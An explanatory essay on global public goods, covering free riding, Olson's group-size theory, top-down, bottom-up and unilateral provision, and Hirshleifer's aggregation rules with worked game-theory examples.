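# Global public goods in technology: top-down and bottom-up provision, and what each requires

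## What a global public good is and why it is undersupplied

A global public good is a good whose benefits reach most of the world, do not run out with use, and go even to those who contributed nothing. For example, the eradication of smallpox let every country stop routine vaccination, including any that had given nothing to the campaign. The ozone layer and published scientific knowledge are also global public goods. The word "good" covers services and conditions as well as objects, so peace and a stable climate count too. Local and national public goods differ from global ones only in their reach. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) gives the examples of a firework display, a local public good that anyone within sight can enjoy, and national defence, a national one.

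Economists developed the theory of public goods mostly with single countries in mind. According to the theory, people who each pursue their own interest will supply too little of a public good, even when all of them would gain from having more. The same applies to states, and in some ways the problem is worse among them.

### Four kinds of goods

A public good is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if using it leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable if nobody can practically keep others from benefiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the modern statement of non-rivalry to the economist Paul Samuelson (1954) and the test of excludability to Richard Musgrave (1959). Goods fall into four kinds, depending on which of the two properties they have.

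| | Others can be kept out | Others cannot practically be kept out |
|---|---|---|
| **One user's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a particular steam engine | Common-pool resource: positions in geostationary orbit |
| **One user's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: an encrypted broadcast | Public good: the idea of the steam engine |

A mill owner can lock others out of using a steam engine, and while it drives one mill it cannot drive another. But any number of engineers can use the idea of the engine at once, and once it is widely known, nobody can take it back. An encrypted broadcast costs no more to send when another household tunes in, but households without a key cannot decode it. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues list geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the turning Earth, with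 the high seas as a natural commons. The orbit is open to all, but each satellite takes up room that another could have used.

Common-pool resources and public goods both invite free riding, which means enjoying a good without helping to provide or maintain it. A government can license a fishery, which is a common-pool resource, and turn unlicensed boats away, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). This remedy doesn't work for a public good such as an intact ozone layer, because no government can exclude anyone from enjoying it.

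Few real goods fit exactly into one cell of the table. In 1955 Stephen Enke objected to Samuelson that highways, hospitals, libraries and even police protection get worse for each user as others use them. According to Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson conceded the point and replied that he had meant the pure public good as an extreme case, with most of what governments do falling somewhere between the extremes. The four labels are probably best read as extreme cases too.

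### How much of a public good is enough

Suppose a country is deciding whether to buy one more unit of something. If the good is private, that unit will serve one user, so it is worth buying when the user's benefit covers the cost. One more unit of a public good serves everybody at the same time. Its value to the world is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each beneficiary. Samuelson's condition for efficient supply follows: the world should keep adding units until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. For *n* countries and an amount *G* of the good,

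MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

where MBᵢ(G) is the benefit that country *i* gets from one more unit, and MC(G) is what that unit costs to produce.

A country that looks only to its own interest stops providing more of the good where its own MBᵢ equals MC, even though MBᵢ is just one term in the sum. If the benefit of each further unit falls as the amount grows, that country stops too early, because one more unit would still be worth more to the world than it costs.

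The condition defines the right amount of the good, but as Samuelson wrote, "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it." Finding it requires knowing what the good is worth to each beneficiary, and beneficiaries who expect to be charged in proportion to the value they report have a reason to understate it. Hammond recounts that Samuelson thought this prevented both the market and any voluntary payment scheme from finding the right amount, and that he proposed no workable substitute.

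### A game with ten countries

Undersupply occurs even when every country knows exactly what the good is worth to every other. Economists usually show this with the linear public goods game, in which contributions add up, although for some real goods the smallest or largest contribution determines how much is supplied.

In a simple example, ten countries each have one unit of money to contribute to a public good or keep. Each unit contributed gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit of 0.3. In Samuelson's terms, the summed marginal benefit is 3 and the marginal cost is 1 at every level of supply, so the efficient outcome is for all ten to contribute. Each country then pays 1 and receives 10 × 0.3 = 3, for a net gain of 2.

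Now let one country hold back while the other nine pay. It receives 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and pays nothing, so it gains 2.7 instead of 2. If it is the only one to pay, it receives 0.3 for its 1 and loses 0.7. The cases in between follow the same pattern:

| Other countries that contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
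| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

In every row, a country does better by 0.7 if it holds back. That figure is the cost of a contribution minus the part of its benefit that returns to the contributor, and it is the same whatever the other countries do. If each country cares only about its own gain and they choose once, without a binding agreement, all ten hold back and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if all had contributed.

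The row with three other contributors shows that four countries that all pay come out ahead by 0.2 each, even with six free riders. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that some subgroup, perhaps much smaller than the whole, can often profit from supplying the good by itself. But the subgroup has its own free-rider problem, because each of the four would gain more by leaving and collecting 0.9 without paying. The remaining three would then each pay 1 to receive 0.9.

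With ten countries, the trap exists when a contribution of 1 returns between 0.1 and 1 to each of them. Below 0.1, the good is not worth its cost even to the world as a whole. Above 1, each country would contribute out of self-interest.

### Group size and the privileged group

The economist Mancur Olson turned this reasoning into a general theory of groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people with a shared interest will not act on it unless the group is small or something besides the shared benefit makes members contribute. Social scientists had commonly assumed that groups would act on their shared interests just as a single person acts on their own. Olson's test case was the state, which commands patriotism and supplies the law and order that other economic activity depends on. Even so, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary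 contributions.

Group size matters in this theory for two reasons, which Olson set out again in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008). A member who acts for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if there are ten identical members, but only a millionth if there are a million. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing and can bargain over it, whereas in a very large group nobody notices, so members have no reason to bargain.

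Olson allowed for an exception, the privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it alone. Suppose one large country in the ten-country game gets 1.2 from every unit contributed, while the others still get 0.3. The large country now contributes 1 and has a net gain of 0.2, while the other nine gain 0.3 each without contributing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". Supply is still below the efficient level, because none of the nine contributes, even though a contribution from any of them would create 3.9 of benefit.

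Polio threatened the United States so badly that the country's own benefit from a vaccine exceeded the cost of developing one, according to Barrett's account for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Many tropical diseases don't threaten any rich country that badly. A vaccine for one of these diseases may be worth far more to all the affected countries together than it costs, but still be too expensive for any one of them. Developing it then requires coordinated effort or aid.

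Olson's claim about group size has not held up as well as his claim about free riding. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) objected that the size claim holds only if the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department whose members must share all computer terminals. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty, so a professor who donates one $500 terminal improves everyone's access by a tenth in the small department and by a hundredth in the large one. The donation is worthwhile only if the professor values full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. Olson's claim holds in this example, but the terminals are a rival good.

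When a good is non-rival, the number of other users doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to pay for it, and a larger group is more likely to include a member who will. Oliver and Marwell imagine that one computer user in a hundred is willing and able to pay for a whole site's network connection. A site with 10 users then has about a 10 percent chance of getting connected, a site with 100 has about a 60 percent chance, and a site with 1,000 is almost certain to be connected. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) showed that larger groups can do better even when members must divide the prize, provided that the burden of each extra unit of effort rises fast enough. Their model is about competing interest groups, so it is a weaker guide to goods that have no opposing side.

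Global public goods are non-rival by definition, so the objection applies fully to them. Doubling the number of countries from ten to twenty leaves a contributor's loss at 0.7 and raises each country's gain from full cooperation from 2 to 5. Adding countries does not weaken the incentive to contribute, but it does seem to make agreements harder to reach and enforce. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to stop cleaning it up if the other stops, and both have reason to believe the threat. When many countries supply a good together, cutting supply to punish one defector hurts all the countries doing the punishing, so the threat is less credible. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which other countries implemented after the United States had declined to join.

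### Why states find it harder

National governments routinely solve this problem within their own countries by compulsion. They tax and conscript people, and prosecute those who evade either. If some authority could similarly tax each of the ten countries 1 and spend the money on the good, each would be 2 better off, and none could gain by refusing to pay, because payment would be compulsory.

No body holds such powers over states. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and although its members are obliged to fund it, joining is voluntary, as it is for treaties. Barrett illustrates the consequences with the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Early warning of a new disease is a global public good, but Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret while the infection spread abroad. They broke no international rule, because the health regulations then in force required countries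 to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The World Health Organization's members have since strengthened those regulations.

A world government would not necessarily be an improvement. Peoples want different things, and Barrett warned, in work published by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, that a single authority would inevitably favour some peoples over others. States have also supplied some global public goods without a world government, but they had to use arrangements that each state found worth joining and keeping.

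### Publicness is partly a choice

Non-rivalry is often inherent in a good, especially knowledge, but excludability depends much more on technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, until digital encryption allowed broadcasters to shut out listeners who had not paid. Kaul and colleagues observe that societies have repeatedly moved goods between public and private, and ask who gets to decide.

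Knowledge can change from a club good to a public good more easily than other goods can. A method that an inventor keeps secret is a club good with very few members, because sharing it would not use it up but outsiders cannot get it. A patent requires the inventor to disclose publicly how the invention works, but for a limited time the law lets the inventor stop others from using it. The inventor can also sell licences to individual users. Publishing the same knowledge without such restrictions makes it a public good.

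Oliver and Marwell faced a small version of this choice in their own research. They had bought a simulation program with a licence that covered their university's whole computer, and they could store it in a private file or a public one. Other people's use cost them nothing, so they made it public. If they had needed to recover the price from other users, they would have had a reason to keep it private.

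That conflict arises throughout the economics of knowledge. Once knowledge exists, an additional user costs nothing, and *Pure and Impure Public Goods* draws the standard conclusion that excluding anyone is inefficient. But if nobody can be excluded, the inventor is like the lone contributor who contributes 1 and gets back 0.3, and may never start. A patent lets the inventor exclude others for some years, which eases the undersupply of inventions but means that fewer people use each one during that time.

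The choice has limits, since no law or device could reserve a stable climate for the countries that paid for it. Knowledge is also far easier to move into the public domain than out of it, because a firm that publishes a secret, whether a chemical process or the trained parameters of an AI model, cannot recall the copies.

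## What separates top-down from bottom-up provision

Two global public goods can be equally open to everyone but be produced in very different ways. The World Health Organization (WHO), whose members are states, led the eradication of smallpox. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and no government asked them to. The smallpox campaign seems top-down and Wikipedia bottom-up, though economists, lawyers and political theorists use those terms in several senses. Some goods, such as satellite navigation, fit neither label.

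### Three routes and four questions

Top-down and bottom-up provision differ in who decides what is supplied, who pays, what makes contributors do their part, and who may take part. The same criteria distinguish a third route, unilateral provision, in which one state, firm or charity acts alone.

| | Top-down | Bottom-up | Unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | States, together | The contributors, under rules they make | The supplier |
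| **Who pays** | Member states, in shares set for each | Contributors, in money or work, as much as they choose | The supplier |
| **What holds contributors to their part** | Obligations of membership, and what other members may do to a defaulter | Their own interest, their reputation and the group's rules | The supplier's own interest in the good |
| **Who may take part** | States that join | Anyone the group's rules admit | Nobody else needs to |

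In top-down provision, the "top" is states acting together, because no authority stands above them. States usually opt in to a treaty by signing and ratifying it. Under WHO's constitution, they must instead opt out of regulations its assembly adopts, which bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. Participation is voluntary either way, as Barrett notes in the paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Loose use of "top-down" can hide this. According to Depledge (2022), in *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?*, such usage led to a widespread belief that the protocol's emission targets were imposed on governments, which had in fact negotiated them.

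Participating states do not have equal influence. In 2001, 24 industrial countries held 61 percent of the quotas and a majority of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, 2003, *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*). Even where every country has a seat, a developing country may send only one delegate, who cannot attend all the talks when several run at once.

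In bottom-up provision, the contributors make the rules, and nobody outside the group decides how much each must contribute. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who spent much of her career studying such groups, reports in *Unlocking Public Entrepreneurship and Public Economies* (2005) that communities have repeatedly organised themselves to provide "surprisingly good local services". She rejects the presumption that public goods require top-down planning and major outside resources. But her evidence comes from local services and shared natural resources, where contributors can often meet and watch one another, so it doesn't show that the same methods work for a good with billions of users.

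Unilateral provision resembles bottom-up provision in that nobody compels the supplier, but the two succeed under different conditions. In the ten-country game, the large country needed only a big enough benefit of its own. The four smaller countries that could gain by contributing together also needed something to stop each of them from leaving. Relying on one supplier leaves everyone else dependent on its continued interest, with no vote on what it supplies.

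### Distinctions that cut across the routes

Whether provision is top-down or bottom-up depends on who makes the decisions, not on where the work is done. The US Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987) draws this distinction between "provision" and "production". Provision covers deciding what to supply, raising and spending the money, setting standards and checking that the producer meets them. Production is turning labour and materials into the good. A town that decides to have its trash collected twice a week has made a provision decision. It can then run its own trucks, or pay a private firm or another government to collect the trash.

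Decisions can be central while production is dispersed, or the reverse. States pursued smallpox eradication together through WHO, but vaccinators had to eliminate the disease in every country where it remained. American policing is an example of the reverse. In 80 metropolitan areas, Ostrom and her colleagues counted 1,159 agencies that served residents directly. Most ran their own patrols. Few ran their own crime laboratories, but all had access to one because small departments could arrange for large agencies to do the work.

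The source of the money doesn't determine whether provision is top-down or bottom-up either. Kaul (2008), in *Providing (Contested) Global Public Goods*, argues that the textbook picture of public goods as state-provided reflects the 1950s, when economists first defined them rigorously, and that public and private actors now generally produce them together. If a treaty requires factories to cut their pollution, the provision is top-down even though the factory owners bear the cost. A scientist on a government salary who chooses to correct errors in an open database, under rules its contributors wrote, takes part in bottom-up provision with public money.

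Bottom-up commitments can be binding, and top-down ones can be voluntary. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, gives the example of the 1992 United Nations climate convention. It obliged all parties to develop and report on national policies, which they could design themselves. The parties also negotiated a shared aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this was not legally binding. Private contributors can bind themselves too, for instance when firms sign a contract to fund a shared project for three years.

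Finally, a group can supply a good by making something or by agreeing on how its members will behave. The states that founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had to pay for a very large facility. The international treaty on pollution from ships makes seas cleaner by prescribing how owners must build and operate oil tankers. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, air traffic controllers must know both English and the local language, and pilots on international flights must know at least one of the two. All three examples are top-down. The QWERTY keyboard, another of Barrett's examples, became a standard in much of the world without any industry group or regulator agreeing on it. None of the three routes describes it well, because nobody decided to supply it.

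### What "bottom-up" means in climate policy

In writing about climate treaties, "bottom-up" usually has a different meaning. Bodansky calls an agreement top-down if it defines the policies and measures its parties must undertake, and bottom-up if each state defines its own commitments. The convention on trade in endangered species is top-down because it prescribes which species to protect and requires permits for imports and exports. The 1991 air quality agreement between the United States and Canada is bottom-up because it largely wrote the two countries' existing domestic programmes into a treaty. The 2015 Paris climate agreement is also bottom-up because it relies on pledges that governments choose for themselves.

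This usage sorts treaties by how much freedom they leave to governments. The contributors are always national governments, and a city, laboratory or firm can take part only through one of them. A government may also choose its pledge freely and then impose it on its own industries by law, so a "bottom-up" treaty can still lead to the state giving orders to the owner of a power station.

A treaty of pledges matches top-down provision on two of the four questions, since states agree on the common framework and only states may join. It differs on payment, because nobody sets a share for each member. It is best described as cooperation between states without set shares, which is still quite different from a community of contributors running its own project. Depledge would drop the top-down and bottom-up metaphor from climate policy altogether, arguing that it confuses how states arrive at commitments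 with what those commitments contain. That is a fair criticism of the labels on their own, but it is weaker once who decides and who pays are treated as separate questions.

### Hard cases

The Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellite network that the United States built and operates, is a case of unilateral provision. The three routes describe how the world comes to have a good, and no group of states decided on GPS or divided its cost. Within the United States, provision is top-down, because the government runs GPS and taxpayers fund it. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) gives global positioning as an example of a good that a single nation has both the ability and some incentive to supply. People everywhere benefit as long as nothing shuts them out. Anomaly adds that such goods can still be undersupplied, because the leaders of each capable state would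 prefer another capable state to pay.

The polio vaccines, which Jonas Salk developed from killed virus and Albert Sabin from weakened live virus, are harder to classify. Barrett treats both as goods that the United States supplied, but the March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for the research. The vaccines count as unilateral provision by a charity because one organisation chose what to fund. Its donors gave by choice, which may suggest bottom-up provision, but they did not run the research together under their own rules.

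These vaccines are now the main tools of WHO's top-down campaign to eradicate polio. The knowledge of how to make a vaccine and the absence of a disease are separate goods, so they can be provided in different ways. Many large undertakings also combine several goods, and we have to ask of each one whether its provision is top-down or bottom-up.

Wikipedia is bottom-up because volunteers contribute their time and decide what the articles contain, mostly under rules they made themselves. Boonen, Brando and colleagues (2019), in *Governing as commons or as global public goods*, cite it as evidence that self-government can work among large numbers of mostly anonymous people, although they expect trust and reputation to take more effort there than in a village. A single charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers, but only that input is produced centrally. If the foundation began to commission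 the articles and turned volunteers away, Wikipedia would become a case of unilateral provision, even if readers noticed no difference.

Deleixhe (2018), in *Is the Governance of the Commons a Model for a New Global Governance?*, characterises digital commons by their resistance to central authority and their rejection of the wage relationship. By that standard, a program written mostly by company employees hardly qualifies, even if anyone may use, copy and change it.

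Applying the four questions gives a less sweeping answer. When an employee writes code on instruction, the employer is the one choosing to contribute, and it can withdraw. If five firms each assign programmers to the program, and no firm can dictate what goes into it, the provision is bottom-up. If one firm employs nearly all the programmers and makes the final decision on every change, the provision is unilateral, even with a few outside volunteers. Open-source software includes projects of both kinds, and the share of salaried authors does not show which kind a project is.

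### "Public goods" or "commons"

Deleixhe's remark about wages is part of a wider dispute in which the choice of words reflects a view about who should hold power. "Commons" can mean a shared resource, such as a pasture, or the community institution that manages it. Boonen and colleagues argue that "commons" and "global public goods" both began as analytical terms and have become rival programmes for governing the world. To show this, they examined nine influential texts by Ostrom and eight by Kaul and her co-authors for their assumptions about power, the state and the proper scale of government.

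One analysis found what political theorists call "power-with" in Ostrom's texts. This kind of power arises among people who communicate and agree on rules, including penalties for breaking them. The analysis found "power-over" in Kaul's texts, meaning the ability to make others act as one wishes. In Kaul's account, this power is needed because free riders will not contribute unless an institution steers or constrains them.

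Who should govern a forest depends on whether it is viewed as a commons or as a means to a global public good. If it is a commons, the people who live in it should have the main authority over it, since they know it best and have the most to lose. If it matters chiefly as a means to a stable climate, which is a global public good, everybody on Earth has a stake. On that view, states and international bodies should have the main authority, and local people become intermediaries for aims that others have set.

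Deleixhe explains how reasoning from public goods leads to central authority. If only compulsion can overcome free riding, states must together act as a substitute for the world government they lack. Deleixhe concludes that this model is closer to an "inchoate world-state" than to a federation with many centres, and prefers the commons as a guide to global governance.

Deleixhe also argues that the physical nature of a good does not settle how people should govern it. Much of Europe's meadow and forest stopped being common land in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Deleixhe attributes this to a change in the relationship between the gentry and the commoners, rather than to the land becoming easier to fence.

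Public goods scholars reply that the definition of a public good does not specify who should govern it. Kaul and colleagues call it a misconception that public goods are state-provided, and partly blame textbooks that leave the state to supply whatever markets cannot. They propose judging each good on three separate scales: how public its consumption is, how public the decisions about it are, and how fairly its benefits are spread. They state expressly that the last two are not part of the definition. They also want the people a good affects to have a say in its provision, and decisions about local goods to be made locally.

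This reply is right about the definition. Non-rivalry and non-excludability describe what happens when people use a good. They imply a need for central authority only if compulsion is the sole way to overcome free riding. Ostrom rejects that premise but still writes about "public goods" throughout. Wikipedia, which Boonen and colleagues class as a commons, also meets the economists' definition of a public good.

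The critics have a stronger case about how people use the phrase. Kaul and colleagues themselves hold that only governments can turn decisions into binding agreements. Boonen and colleagues object that proposals for wider participation tend to come as an afterthought, once experts have decided which goods count and who should supply them. They concede that communities have their own hierarchies and exclusions, so bottom-up provision is not necessarily democratic.

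A deeper disagreement concerns who is entitled to decide. Deleixhe describes a view of the commons in which only those who actively help produce a commons may share in decisions about its use. Kaul and colleagues extend that right to everyone the good affects. In a village irrigation system, these are largely the same people, but most beneficiaries of a global public good contribute nothing to it. A volunteer community that governs itself well can therefore still be a small group making decisions for the world, and its members might object to a treaty body for the same reason.

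### The definitions

In top-down provision, states decide together to supply a good and do so through a treaty or an international body, with a set share for each member. In bottom-up provision, also called community provision, people, laboratories, firms or places choose to contribute under rules they make themselves. In unilateral provision, one state, firm or charity supplies the good alone.

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" describe arrangements for providing goods, not the goods themselves, so one good can be provided in several ways at once. In polycentric systems, many independent centres of decision contribute to the same good. A treaty built on national pledges is a looser form of cooperation between states, not bottom-up provision. "Common-pool resource" describes a kind of good, whoever governs it.

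## How separate contributions combine into one good

Whether a treaty, a community or a single state can supply a global public good depends partly on how separate contributions combine. In the ten-country game, they added up, as economists had traditionally assumed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed goods whose amount depends instead on the smallest or the largest contribution. The way contributions combine is the good's aggregation rule, which economists call its "aggregator technology".

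### The rules

Suppose three contributors give 1, 4 and 7 units. Let xᵢ be what contributor *i* gives, and X the amount of the good everyone gets.

For a summation good, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is 12 here. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, because emitting a tonne less carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate anywhere.

In a weighted sum, X = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, some contributors' units count for more than others'. Wind carries sulphur from power stations, so a lake gains more from pollution cuts upwind of it than from cuts elsewhere. If the smallest contributor's units count three times and everyone else's count once, the total is 14.

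Contributions to a threshold good achieve nothing until their total reaches some minimum, T. Physicists can't use half a particle accelerator, for example. Contributions of 1, 4 and 7 total 12, which is enough if T = 10 but achieves nothing if T = 13.

For a weakest-link good, X is the smallest contribution, so X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells Hirshleifer's example of a dike around a circular island. If the islanders build sections 1, 4 and 7 feet high, a 2-foot flood will come in over the lowest one. Barrett's paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts antibiotic resistance in this class, because resistant bacteria that emerge in one careless country can spread to all the others.

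For a best-shot good, X is the largest contribution, so X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 7. Research often works this way. Once one laboratory has found how to make a vaccine, less successful attempts elsewhere add nothing.

Arce and Sandler think that pure weakest-link and best-shot forms are uncommon among the problems countries share, and that softer versions often fit better. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still add something. Protecting one computer against viruses, for example, helps a network even if other machines on it are less protected. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones still help. The world gained from having both the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, regardless of which was better.

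Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave a formula for the cases between summation and weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each rank a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the rule is summation. If w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the rule is weakest link. If the weights fall from the smallest contribution to the largest, the good is weaker-link, and if they rise, it is better-shot. The table applies each rule to contributions of 1, 4 and 7 and shows how much the good grows if one contributor adds a unit.

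| Rule | Amount of the good | Giver of 1 adds a unit | Giver of 4 adds a unit | Giver of 7 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 12 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weighted sum (weights 3, 1, 1) | 14 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Threshold of 13 | Nothing | The whole good | The whole good | The whole good |
| Weakest link | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker link (weights 1, ½, ¼) | 4.75 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Best shot | 7 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
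| Better shot (weights ¼, ½, 1) | 9.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +1 |

Under weakest link, 9 of the 12 units are wasted because nothing above the lowest contribution has any effect. Under best shot, the 5 units from the two smaller contributors are wasted. Contributors who understood the rule would change how much they gave, so each rule creates a different game.

### Summation and threshold games

The usual game for a summation good is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each of the ten countries did better by holding back. But according to Barrett, the first unit of pollution usually costs almost nothing to remove, so a country will make some cuts for its own sake. After that, each country's efforts can weaken the others'. If further cuts bring smaller benefits, one country's cuts give its neighbours less reason to make their own. Polluting industries may also grow in countries that have not acted.

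A weighted sum creates the same dilemma, but more strongly for some countries than for others. A country that receives most of its own pollution has a stronger reason to cut it than one whose pollution blows abroad. Arce and Sandler point out that the countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur were similar in this respect, whereas the United Kingdom, which did not sign, was very different.

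A threshold can turn the dilemma into a coordination game, in which each person benefits from contributing if enough others contribute too. Suppose each of three contributors loses 1 for every unit they add and gains 5 if the total reaches the threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 13 and the total is 12, whoever adds the last unit loses 1 and gains 5.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 8 to 16, with every value equally likely. One more unit raises the chance of success by only an eighth. The unit is therefore worth 0.625 to its giver, less than it costs, but 1.875 to the three contributors together, so they again face a prisoners' dilemma. If scientists could narrow the range to between 10 and 14, the same unit would be worth 1.25 to its giver, more than it costs.

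The same problem arises with dangerous climate tipping points. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* cites work by Barrett and Dannenberg showing that uncertainty about where the threshold lies restores the prisoners' dilemma. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that this uncertainty may have to fall to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value before it prompts collective action. Even that may not be enough. In one version of the experiment, groups contributed less than the $132 they needed to be certain of averting catastrophe.

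### Weakest-link games

When the smallest contribution sets the amount of the good, nobody gains by giving more than the others or can free ride on their contributions. Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be much milder in this case than when contributions are added together. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. If a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, those who shirk also endanger themselves.

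Experiments have shown that coordination is harder than this suggests. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe a standard one in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. The payoffs follow a simple formula:

payoff = 60 + 20 × (lowest number in the group) − 10 × (own number)

Each player earns 130 if everyone picks 7, and 70 if everyone picks 1. Any outcome in which all the players pick the same number is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing their number alone. All the players would prefer the equilibrium at 7, but when groups play repeatedly, the average number falls below 2 and the lowest soon approaches 1.

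A small risk of mistakes is enough to explain the collapse. Picking 1 earns 70 for certain. Picking 2 earns 80 if nobody else picks 1 and 60 if anybody does, so it is worth the risk only if there is a better than even chance that all the others avoid 1. In a group of eight, if each of the other seven has a 90 percent chance of avoiding 1, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. In a group of four, it would be about 73 percent. A large group can therefore fail even when its members want the same thing and nearly all of them are reliable.

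Institutions can reduce this risk. In one experiment that Caparrós and Finus report, players could form a team in which each member proposed a number and the lowest proposal applied to everyone on the team, so no member could let the others down. Players confirmed the teams about 90 percent of the time, and the lowest numbers rose, although not to 7. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) found that coordination also improved when players bargained over how to divide what they had produced together. That method needs something to divide, which a non-rival good doesn't provide by itself.

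Countries may also want different amounts. Suppose now that three countries would choose levels of 1, 4 and 7 if each were sure the others would match it. Without an inducement they cannot get above 1, because the least willing country will go no higher. The country that wants 7 can solve this problem by paying the one that wants 1 to do more, but reassurance alone cannot. In Caparrós and Finus's model, no agreement that raises supply is stable without such payments, but at least one is always stable with them. Stability is easiest to achieve when one or two countries want much more than the rest, though the gains from cooperation then tend to be smaller.

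Even a weakest-link good can be a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose that every country but one has eliminated a disease. The last country will eliminate it too if ending vaccination saves the country more than elimination costs, and Barrett judges that smallpox met this condition. If the saving is smaller than the cost, the disease will not be eradicated unless somebody pays or compels the last country to eliminate it.

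### Best-shot games

Suppose a vaccine costs 50 to develop and is worth 60 to each of two countries. If one country develops it, that country gains 10 and the other gains 60. Each would rather let the other develop it, but if both wait, neither gains anything. Game theorists call this chicken, or the volunteer's dilemma when there are many players.

If neither country knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each develops the vaccine with a probability of one sixth. Waiting is then worth 60 ÷ 6 = 10, the same as acting. About 69 percent of the time, nobody develops the vaccine. If the two countries tossed a coin to decide who should do it, their average gain would rise from 10 to 35. Arce and Sandler propose institutions that would similarly signal to each country which part to play. Each country gains by following the signals, so nobody has to force it to.

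*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that confirmed the prediction that free riding is worst under best shot and mildest under weakest link. The players moved in sequence, which probably helps explain why weakest link did better there than in the number-picking game, since a player who has seen the other contributions does not have to guess them.

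### All-or-nothing goods

Barrett gives a rule for goods that either exist or don't, where C is the cost of the good and B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ are the benefits to each country, from largest to smallest. If B₁ > C, the world will probably get the good, and the country that benefits most may well pay for it alone. If B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > C > B₁, no country will pay for the whole good, so countries must coordinate their contributions. If C is greater than the sum of the benefits, the world is better off without the good.

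For example, take four countries with benefits of 60, 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 120.

| Cost | What the rule predicts | Net gain to the world from supply |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The country that gains 60 probably acts alone | 70 |
| 100 | No country acts alone, so they must share the cost | 20 |
| 130 | Nobody supplies the good, and nobody should | −10 |

If the project cost 100 and the countries paid in proportion to their benefits, they would pay 50, 25, 16.7 and 8.3, and each would have a net gain of a sixth of its benefit. The project could go ahead without the country that gains 10, because the other three countries' benefits total 110. But if the country that gains 30 left, the remaining benefits would total only 90 and the project would fail, so that country cannot free ride. This may be why Barrett thinks such projects are likely to succeed once countries coordinate, although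 the essential countries may haggle over their shares.

Barrett's optimism about goods that one country can supply is compatible with Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods suffer the worst undersupply. The outcome depends on whether the supplier can choose the amount. Anomaly gives the example of a missile system for diverting asteroids. A state that built one for its own protection might settle for a modest version, and smaller systems elsewhere would not make up the difference. When a good cannot be supplied in part, even a selfish supplier has to provide the full amount.

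### What the rules predict about the three routes

The aggregation rule affects who must take part, whether somebody has to enforce contributions, and where help to poorer contributors does most good.

| Rule | Who must take part | Need for enforcement | Best use of help | Most promising route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Enough contributors to make up most of the total | High if contributing costs more than it returns to the giver | Buying the cheapest units | Top-down for costly contributions, bottom-up for cheap ones |
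| Weighted sum | Those whose units count most | As for summation | Contributors with high weights | Top-down, among the few that matter most |
| Threshold | Enough contributors to reach the minimum | Low if everyone knows the minimum | Closing the last gap | Top-down or bottom-up, with pledges that take effect only if the total is enough |
| Weakest link | Everyone | Low among similar contributors that trust one another | The lowest contributor | Top-down, with payments to those who would do least |
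| Best shot | One able supplier | None if that supplier gains enough | Using the result | Unilateral, or top-down if the cost is too high for one |

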